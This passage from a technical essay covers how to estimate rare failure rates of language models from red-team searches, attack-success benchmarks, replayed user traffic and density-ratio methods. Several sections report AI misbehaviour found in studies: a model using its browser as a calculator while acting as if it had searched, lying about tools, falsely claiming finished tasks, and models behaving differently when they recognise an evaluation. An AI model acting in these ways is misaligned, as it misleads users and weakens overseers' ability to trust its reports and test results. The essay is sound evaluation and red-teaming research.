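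*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses an altered copy of the model that gives unsafe answers more often. On 313 harmful requests from a benchmark and on questions designed to draw out flattery or false statements, its estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate failure probabilities of about 0.0001. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. The comparison on harmful requests excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure, so it is little evidence of how accurate the method is for the rarest failures.

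The prompts were fixed benchmark questions, and the paper leaves a realistic distribution of users' prompts to future work. It estimates the worst risk on unseen prompts, but those prompts were paraphrases of the same benchmark requests. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

Yang and colleagues trained altered copies of two models and tested them on more than 300 events, again for fixed inputs. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. For GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but too coarse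 to show that an update has halved the failure rate.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through possible answers that favours extreme ones by a known factor. The paper studies how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

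Weighted ensemble sampling generates every token from the original model. At several points, it groups the unfinished answers by signs of how they may end, continues more copies from groups with few answers, and drops some answers from groups with many. Each copy carries an equal share of its group's weight. If a group holds two unfinished answers with a total weight of 0.02 and is continued as ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.002. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the answers that fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased however the method groups the answers.

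The choice of grouping affects how noisy the estimate is. Liu and colleagues tested a small model that wrote toxic continuations of one story opening at a rate of 0.0000124, using 14,336 samples per run. Their best grouping was as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by toxicity alone was only as precise as direct sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates across runs was larger than the rate itself.

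Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on benchmark requests from several categories of harm, using 1,024 samples per run. Across three categories, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method from *Estimating Tail Risks*. But failures were common enough in some categories for direct sampling to work well. At the highest failure rate, 0.038, an estimate from 1,024 ordinary samples would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, below the 0.0076 they report for their method.

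Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 0.000044 to 0.00029, and reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. Two methods whose proposals were built for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, while the weighted ensemble estimates were within 15% of the true rate. Red teams often revise their definitions, so a log they can rescore is valuable. As with the other methods in this group, the probabilities apply to sampled answers to prompts the researchers chose, not to a distribution of real use.

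### What a recorded search gives up

A search that records its probabilities may find fewer failures than people who search freely. A human red-teamer can follow a hunch or change course after an odd reply, and nobody can say how likely that choice was. The 50 briefs keep some of this freedom, but the attacker model must turn each one into a prompt by itself. None of these studies compared its search with human red-teamers, so the size of any loss is unknown.

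The loss can make an estimate far too low even when every recorded probability is exact. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured how often versions of an 8-billion-parameter model wrote insecure code in response to fixed prompts. In one task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 0.00012. The proposal's batch of 1,024 answers contained none of those failing programs, and the weighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. In the seven cases where at least 90% of the directly sampled failures had a match in the batch, the weighted estimates were within 40% of the direct ones.

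Reichherzer and colleagues made a second estimate from the same batch by measuring how quickly the failure rate changed as they strengthened the proposal's bias towards failure, then extrapolating back to the original model. This estimate came within a third of the directly measured rate in the case where weighting missed almost everything. The method does not require reproducing the right failures, but it assumes that the trend stays straight. For an earlier version of the model on the same task, the estimate was five times too high.

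Recording also has to begin before the search, so it cannot supply probabilities for failures that a red team has already collected. A company with years of human red-teaming logs still needs one of the methods for missing densities. But the old failures can help design a new search. Red-teamers can sort them into types and write a brief for each, and new prompts drawn from those briefs will have known probabilities.

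## Measuring the rate from a sample of real use instead

Even when a search records its probabilities, importance weighting still needs p(x), which few red teams can write down. A developer with a log of users' prompts needs neither density, because they can draw prompts from the log at random and count how often the model fails. Every prompt then has a weight of 1, and the standard error follows from the number of failures.

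On this view, the purpose of red-teaming is to prove that the model can fail in particular ways and to give engineers cases to study. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept this use as a type of "existence proof", but they object to comparing attack success rates that measure different things or measure them inaccurately.

### What an attack success rate estimates

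Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a population of harmful requests, a definition of success, and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own accurately.

Published comparisons often fail the first test. In one, a new attack method scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. But the new method sampled 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgment, while the older one sampled only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from another evaluation and gave them, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.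 The best attack method in the original evaluation had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

The second test concerns the requests and the judge. Of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in that evaluation, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose fulfilment would clearly break the provider's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. As for the judge, let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected attack success rate is

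TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose α is 0.5 for two systems. The judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system's answers, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second's. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the first system scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.46.

The number of answers per prompt and the judge's errors both affect f, so they affect the estimate even when the weights are exact. A random sample of real use has the right population of prompts and the right number of answers per prompt, but it still needs a judge to identify the failures.

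### No bound without a link

Kaur argues against estimating deployment harm rates from prompts drawn from any other distribution. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on n prompts drawn from a test distribution Q. This limits the harm rate under Q. But all the harm could lie in a region that Q almost never samples and that makes up nearly all of the deployment distribution P. The test result would look the same, so without an assumption linking P to Q, the result puts no upper bound on the harm rate under P.

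Each weighting method supplies such a link. Classifier weights, for example, rely on the assumption that prompts with the same features fail equally often, whoever wrote them. Kaur also measured how much common benchmarks differ from ordinary prompts, which suggests that the link needs to be justified.

Using a sample of past use also requires assumptions, because the developer wants to know about future use, often of a model that nobody has used yet. The developer has to assume that next month's prompts will resemble last month's and that the model will behave in the test as it does in the product. OpenAI has checked these assumptions against measured rates.

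### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw user messages uniformly from the traffic of an existing model, keep each conversation up to the sampled message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools. The share of replies in each category is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same grader measures the actual rate in its traffic.

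The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, developer traffic and conversations with attachments. Strictly speaking, the forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversations that were included.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release. After release, it registered new forecasts from an improved simulation, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

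According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That is good for rates of a few in 100,000, but many rates barely change between models, so copying the previous model's rate could also do well. For GPT-5.4, simulation beat this naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score over all 20 was no better. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and simulation was closer than the naive forecast in eight of those.

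The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' prompts would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. So the old model's prompts were a fairly good sample for the new one, and the main difficulty was reproducing f.

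Replaying real conversations also makes the test hard to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, against at least 98.9% for each type of conventional evaluation. This matters for weighting because a model that recognises a red team's prompts may fail on them more or less often than on users' prompts of the same kind. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models working as agents and found that all of them did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or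 wrong.

### Turning selected failures into rates

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with Challenging Prompts, a set of evaluations that use real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Like the prompts on a red team's list, these were selected because they produced failures. The comparison appears to be the closest published test of estimating frequencies from selected failures without weights.

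They first compared how often each method predicted the direction of change. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the selected prompts did so in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the selected prompts in 16. Three of the selected prompts' six misses among the 13 larger changes were for extremism, where every model scored 0.0% unsafe on those prompts, so they predicted no change.

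To get rates, they fitted a line for each category on logarithmic scales,

log q = a · log x + b,

where x is the share of selected prompts that drew an unsafe reply and q is the rate measured in real use. They estimated a and b from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's value of x to predict its q. The results, per 100,000 replies, were as follows.

| Category | Measured after release | Simulation | Selected prompts, converted | Previous model's rate |
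|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |

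Simulation was more accurate than the converted scores in six of the nine categories. Williams and colleagues do not call this result confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the converted scores more accurate.

The conversion came within a factor of about two in seven of the nine categories, but the previous model's rate, which does not use the selected prompts, was closer than the conversion in five. Much of the conversion's accuracy came from the past rates used to fit it.

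The hate category shows why the prompts added so little. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of the selected prompts, about 1,000 times its measured rate of 11.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 2.1%, about 120 times its measured rate of 17.8 per 100,000. Because this ratio varies so much, the fitted line depends only weakly on the share of unsafe replies. The published figures imply a value of a near 0.16, at which tripling that share raises the predicted rate by only a fifth.

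This counts against any single conversion factor between an attack success rate and a failure rate, even within one category and with a fixed set of prompts. It counts less against importance weighting, which gives each prompt its own weight. If GPT-5.2 failed on fewer of the selected prompts but on ones more common in real use, correct weights would account for that and a fitted line could not. The line also had two parameters fitted to only three points. On the other hand, real users had written the selected prompts, which is an advantage over most red-team logs.

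Weights would not have helped in the two worst cases, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, where the converted estimates were too low by factors of about 16 and more than 30. GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% unsafe on the selected prompts for both, so a weighted estimate would have been zero. Kaur's argument covers this situation, with no failures on one distribution and 11.4 per 100,000 replies on another.

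The conversion also requires measured failure rates for earlier models. Those rates come from random samples of real use, which the conversion is meant to replace, and an outside red team doesn't have them. A direct test of weighting would give each selected prompt its own weight and compare the weighted total with the measured rates in the table.

### A public stand-in for private conversations

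Outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, and was right 63.9% of the time.

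Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. WildChat has few conversations of that type, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

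An outside auditor usually cannot see a model's hidden reasoning. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error rose much more for estimates of concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with models from four companies and ranked the models by how often a judge found any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Petri's scenarios are synthetic and chosen to provoke serious failures, so the agreement is some evidence that a deliberately unrepresentative test can rank models well even when its absolute rates mean little. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common, less serious failures may drive both rankings, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare failures.

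WildChat could also serve as the reference sample for classifier weights, which would let an outside red team weight its log without help from the developer. WildChat's errors would then carry over into the weights. An error of a factor of two or three is tolerable when the unweighted attack success rate is 300 times too high, as in the example with four kinds of prompt.

### Drawing risky items more often

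A uniform sample spends most of its effort on prompts that never cause trouble. Social media companies have the same problem when they measure how often users see content that breaks the rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. A classifier gives each item a risk score s, and the system draws items with probability proportional to

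views × (s + ε),

where the small constant ε keeps every item in play. A language model labels the drawn items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its probability of being drawn.

This is importance weighting with a known proposal distribution, and it also works for prompts. The log is a finite list, so each entry's target probability is one divided by the length of the list. The program that draws the entries records q, the probability of drawing each one. Computing the weights therefore doesn't require the probability of a prompt under any language model.

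Suppose the overall failure rate is 0.000725, as in the example, and a risk score picks out a tenth of users' prompts that contains nine-tenths of the failures. If half of 1,000 draws come from that tenth, the estimated rate has a standard deviation of 0.00051, about the same as with 2,800 uniform draws. At Pinterest, sampling with risk scores multiplied the share of violations among sampled items by 6 to 11.

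Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population in which 0.5% of items broke the rules and raised the score to different powers. A power of 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score, and a power of 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. With a power of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1, because a few violations with low scores got very large weights. Making the classifier worse widened the interval by up to 63% but kept the bias below 0.3%. A bad classifier therefore reduces precision, whereas a bad estimate of q in the earlier methods makes the result less accurate.

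Labelling errors are harder to deal with, because false alarms swamp rare failures just as they swamp rare kinds of prompt. For a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and misses nothing, the example's failure rate would come out at 0.0017 instead of 0.000725. Weighted red-team results have the same error on average, because a false alarm on a kind-A prompt carries a weight of 18. Dobi and colleagues correct for it with

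(measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

but at low rates a small error in the FPR ruins the answer. Having people check the flagged items removes the false alarms, though it does not recover the failures that the labeller missed.

### Three divided by the number of draws

If the failure rate is μ, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives approximately

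μ ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After n draws without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, gives a bound of 0.57%, and 2,100 prompts give 0.14%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing the smaller test without a failure.

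For rare failures, the sample needed soon becomes impractically large. Bounding the rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 draws without a failure, and bounding it below one in ten million takes 30 million. Estimating a rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about a billion draws if the rate is one in ten million. A service with ten million prompts a day would produce such a failure about once a day, but a simulation with a million conversations would have only a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

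Defenders of search reply that these are the failures red teams exist to find. Even one case a day of a severe harm may be too many, and no random sample of practical size would reveal it. Kaur's analysis partly supports them. It compares a clean test with a single observed failure as evidence on whether a harm rate is p or half of p. If the clean test has 520 prompts, the single failure is the stronger evidence when p is below about 0.0013, and at p = 0.0001 it carries 26 times as much information. But this applies to a failure that turns up in independent draws, and a failure found by a determined search is much less surprising.

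OpenAI calls simulation a complement to red-teaming, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers simulation alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing. Past traffic also reveals little about new kinds of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

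Even if search is needed to find failures, their frequency need not come from the search. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing a skewed sample of traffic and correcting for the skew, as Pinterest does. The sample could favor prompts with a high risk score, and a red team's failures could be used to train that score. Suppose a log of a billion prompts, which is 100 days of traffic for that service, contains 100 that would make the model fail. If the score places all 100 among the riskiest 100,000 prompts, running the model on those 100,000 is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10%.

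If the red team knew of only half the ways the model fails, the score might place just 50 of the 100 failures there. Another 100,000 random draws from the rest of the log would have a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of the other 50. The estimate would almost always be half the true rate, but if a draw did find one, the estimate would be about 100 times too high.

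## How far red-team prompts lie from ordinary prompts

The case for sampling real use is strongest if red-team prompts differ so much from ordinary ones that no weighting of red-team results could estimate how often ordinary prompts cause failures. Statisticians have worked out how large a difference weighting can correct for with a given number of attempts.

### Why the required sample grows exponentially

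When two distributions differ greatly, the first symptom is weight degeneracy, in which a few samples carry nearly all the weight. The relevant measure of difference is the KL divergence from the search to the target,

L = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

which is the average log weight of users' prompts. Suppose L is 30 nats and the log weights follow a bell curve. In 1,000 attempts, the largest weight would typically be about 0.007 and would make up most of the total. The average of the weights, which ought to be 1, would be about 0.00001. The missing weight belongs to prompts that users write all the time and that a search of this length almost never produces.

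Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about e^L attempts are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, provided the log weights of users' prompts cluster around their average. A typical user prompt then has a weight near e^L, so the search produces such prompts about e^L times less often than users do. With far fewer than e^L attempts, the log probably contains no such prompts. The result gives an order of magnitude, because the margin on either side of e^L grows with the spread of the log weights.

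Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, reached a similar limit by a different argument. The KL divergence of n attempts' weights from equal weights is at most log n, which occurs when one attempt has all the weight. So n attempts cannot represent a gap much larger than log n nats. This limit is about 6.9 nats for 1,000 attempts and 10.6 nats for the 38,961 attacks in the log of Ganguli and colleagues.

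Text exceeds these limits quickly because the divergence adds up over tokens. If red-team and user prompts differ by 0.5 nats per token, the gap over a 60-token prompt is 30 nats, which requires about e³⁰, or ten trillion, attempts. A log of 38,961 attempts would suffice at that length only if the difference were below about 0.18 nats per token. In the news-article experiment of Deng and colleagues, a language model differed by at least 0.19 nats per token from the human text it had learned to imitate, and red teams don't try to imitate ordinary users.

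Calculations based on the variance of the weights look even worse. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of density ratios for sequences, shows that the mean square of the weights grows exponentially with length. If each token multiplies it by 1.5, 60 tokens multiply it by 37 billion. But the variance can overstate the number of attempts needed. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples uses 100 flips of a fair coin to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 samples based on the divergence and 2.8 million based on the variance.

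### Only the failures have to be close

A search that never writes a recipe request cannot estimate how often users ask for recipes. It may still estimate the failure rate, if the model doesn't fail on recipe requests. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for rare events, which replaces the target distribution with the target restricted to the event. For a red team, that is the distribution of failing prompts as users write them,

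p_F(x) = p(x) f(x)/μ.

The plain estimator then needs about e^(L_F) attempts to come close to μ in relative terms, where

L_F = Σ p_F(x) log [p_F(x)/q(x)]

is the gap between users' failing prompts and everything the search produces.

An example adapted from their paper shows how much difference this can make. The target is 100 flips of a fair coin, the search is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a "failure" is 90 heads or more, which has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The two coins are 51 nats apart overall, or about half a nat per flip. But sequences with at least 90 heads are common for the biased coin, and the failure gap is only 1.6 nats. With 500 attempts, the weighted estimate has a relative error of about 10%. (These figures come from the binomial formula. The paper prints much larger sample sizes for this example.)

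The table compares the coins with the earlier example of four kinds of prompt. The last column gives the failure gap for a random sample of real use, which is log(1/μ) because a fraction μ of those prompts fail.

| Example | Gap between all outcomes (nats) | Failure gap of the search (nats) | Failure gap of random sampling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 coin flips | 51.1 | 1.6 | 38.7 |
| Four kinds of prompt | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

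In the four-kinds example, the failure gap is larger than the overall gap, so looking only at failures does not always make the gap smaller. The failure gap is still below the 7.2 nats for random sampling, so the search is better by this measure, although its estimate had the larger standard deviation. Most of that deviation comes from the few runs that include a kind-A failure, and Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor measure of accuracy when weights have such long tails.

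For real prompts, the failure gap could be small if the users who encounter failures write much as red-teamers do. A gap of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over 60 tokens, which requires about 400 attempts, even if ordinary prompts are 30 nats away. The gap could also be large, because a user who asks for something dangerous in one plain sentence writes very differently from an attacker model that produces elaborate paragraphs.

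A search can aim at the right failures and still have a large error. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) uses the failure gap to compare search methods for rare events in simulated physical systems. A standard method centres the search on the single most likely failure. The paper proves that this method's relative error still grows as the event becomes rarer, because the search doesn't match how failures spread out around that point. Likewise, a red team could choose the right topic and still have a large gap if its wording varied in the wrong ways.

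The smaller gap also helps only the plain estimator. The self-normalised estimator needs the search to represent all of users' prompts, which takes about e^L attempts. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that with fewer attempts and well-concentrated log weights, there is a set of prompts that makes up a tiny share of the target but that the self-normalised estimator will almost always put at 100%. This is a problem for classifier weights, which worked best with self-normalisation in Grover and colleagues' experiments.

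The failure gap, like the failure rate, is hard to measure because failures are rare in real use. The gap is an average over failing prompts from real use, and in the four-kinds example, 10,000 random prompts contain only about seven of them. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that computing such a divergence takes detailed knowledge of the target, and that people use importance sampling because they lack that knowledge. The overall gap is no substitute, because failures contribute to it only in proportion to their share of use. At a failure rate of 0.000725, adding 10 nats to the failure gap would add only 0.007 nats to the overall gap.

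### The density chasm

Even with enough attempts, the team has to learn the weights with a classifier, which can fail when there is a density chasm, meaning that the red-team and ordinary prompt distributions are too far apart. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found that such classifiers failed when the KL divergence between two distributions exceeded about 20 nats.

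A classifier can underestimate the gap between red-team and ordinary prompts because log loss barely penalizes it for underestimating extreme odds. If the gap is 30 nats and the two collections are the same size, the correct odds that a typical user prompt came from the reference sample are about ten trillion to one. A classifier that gives odds of three million to one has a log loss only 0.0000003 higher on that prompt, but its weight for the prompt is too small by a factor of about three million. To learn the correct odds, the classifier would need prompts of a kind that both sources produce, and neither collection contains any.

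Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a case with no other source of error. They used two bell curves, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other a million times narrower. The classifier had the correct mathematical form and a single adjustable number, which they set by trying a grid of values. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, its estimate was still far from the true ratio. Over the range they tested, exponential increases in sample size reduced the error only linearly. The gap is about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rule of thumb and not a safe limit. The failure is still consistent with the sample-size theorem, since e^13.3 is about 600,000, far more than 10,000.

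A classifier in this state can also greatly underestimate the gap. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) gave a classifier 100,000 samples from pairs of normal distributions whose true divergences were 200 and 356 nats. It estimated 22 and 20 nats, respectively. If a classifier estimates a divergence of 20 nats between red-team prompts and users' prompts, the true figure could be 20 or several hundred.

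### Crossing the gap in small steps

Rhodes and colleagues proposed to replace one easy classification task with several hard ones:

1. Create a series of intermediate datasets that gradually turn one collection into the other. With numerical data, each new point blends a random pair of points, one from each collection, in proportions that shift along the series. With discrete data, it takes some components from one member of the pair and the rest from the other.
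2. Train a classifier on each pair of neighbouring datasets, which are similar enough to be hard to tell apart.
3. Multiply the estimated ratios: p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁)(p₁/p₂) … (pₘ₋₁/pₘ). The intermediate densities cancel, so nobody needs to know them.

On the two bell curves, this telescoping method was more accurate with 100 samples than the single classifier with 100,000. On artificial data with 320 dimensions, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, whereas single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

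Srivastava and colleagues, who include all three of the method's inventors, later demonstrated a weakness in it. Each classifier trains only on two neighbouring datasets, but the method multiplies all the classifiers' ratios at the same point. In their example, the two distributions were well separated and three intermediate datasets connected them. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions but wrong on samples from the two ends, and the product of their ratios was wrong there too. A red team needs weights for its failing prompts, which lie at one end of the series, and the classifiers near the other end would not have trained on anything like them.

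Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish between the two original distributions and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The classifier gives x a score h_c(x) for each distribution c, and the estimated log ratio is the difference between the scores for the two original distributions. Because the classifier trains on samples from every distribution, its estimate should hold wherever any of them has data.

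| Test | True divergence (nats) | Single classifier | Telescoping | One classifier for all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, closer pair | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| Bell curves, farther pair | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

These are large improvements, but an error of even a few nats makes a weight very inaccurate. The best estimate for the first pair is 3 nats too high, so the weights are typically off by a factor of about 20. In the 40-dimensional test, the error of 20 nats corresponds to a factor of nearly 500 million. Srivastava and colleagues give no bounds on the error and caution that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the results.

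*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (Choi, Meng et al., 2021) takes the number of intermediate distributions to infinity. It defines a continuous path of distributions p_t from t = 0 to t = 1 and trains a single neural network to estimate the time score, which is the rate at which log p_t(x) changes with t at each point x. Integrating the time score along the path gives the log ratio between the two end distributions. This avoids training a separate classifier for every step, and on a two-dimensional test it was more accurate than telescoping with nine intermediate distributions.

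Later work mostly refines the path. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) makes the time score easier to learn and provides theoretical guarantees that earlier path methods lacked. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) notes that telescoping with only a few steps does not fully bridge the density chasm. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) adapts the path to the data to keep the variance low, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the numerical integration with a formula. The last paper still describes estimates as unstable and inaccurate when the distributions overlap weakly and no path connects them.

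### What lies between an ordinary prompt and an adversarial one

All of these remedies need intermediate or auxiliary distributions, and it is unclear what those would be for prompts. Averaging two pictures gives something like a picture, but averaging a request for a recipe and a red-team prompt does not give a text. Rhodes and colleagues consider their method promising for language because it works on discrete data, but their discrete experiment used grids of handwritten characters, and none of their experiments used text. Nobody appears to have published a series of distributions that leads from ordinary prompts to red-team prompts.

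The discrete recipe would splice texts, taking the first 20 tokens from a user's prompt and the next 40 from a red-teamer's. A classifier could recognise a spliced text by the break where the two parts join, so even the first step away from real prompts might be a chasm.

Mixing whole prompts fails for a different reason. A dataset with half its prompts from users and half from the search overlaps with both, but a typical user prompt is half as common in it as in real use, so if the full gap is 30 nats, nearly all of it remains between the mixture and the search. Closing it in tenfold steps would take about 13 mixtures, and the last would contain one user prompt in ten trillion. A mixture might still serve as an auxiliary distribution for the single classifier of Srivastava and colleagues, but it would add no new prompts to the region between the two sources, where the classifier needs data.

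Rewriting may be more promising. A language model could rewrite each red-team prompt in stages, making it slightly more ordinary each time. Telescoping needs only samples from each stage, not the probability of each rewritten prompt, which nobody can compute. But the model's style would have to be gone by the last stage, or the classifier would use it to tell rewritten prompts from real ones.

A team could also combine classifiers with fitted language models, using the identity

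p/q = (p/p̂) · (p̂/q̂) · (q̂/q).

Here p̂ is a model of users' prompts and q̂ is a model of the search's prompts. The ratio p̂/q̂ comes directly from the two models' token probabilities, however large the gap between them. Classifiers then have to learn only how each model differs from the prompts it imitates. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, a classifier could detect 0.19 nats per token of such a difference, or about 11 nats over 60 tokens, which is within the 20-nat rule of thumb. But the classifier for p/p̂ would train on ordinary prompts and their imitations, while the estimate needs its output on red-team prompts. Srivastava and colleagues found the same weakness in telescoping.

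### Measured distances between prompt sets

Published measurements show that adversarial prompts differ from ordinary ones, but they don't give the difference in nats. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average word-frequency similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. Neural embeddings gave 0.19 and 0.055. Part of this gap may reflect the variety of ordinary queries, which cover so many topics that they may not resemble one another much either.

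By two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Weights learned for one therefore wouldn't suit the other, and a team could not assume that weights transfer between adversarial collections in general.

LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, but Kaur stresses that this is only part of what a deployed model receives. Real traffic also includes requests for harmful help and deliberate attacks, and a benchmark could be close to these prompts even if it is far from ordinary queries. Much of a model's failure rate may come from these prompts, so the failure gap would have to be measured on them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial prompts.

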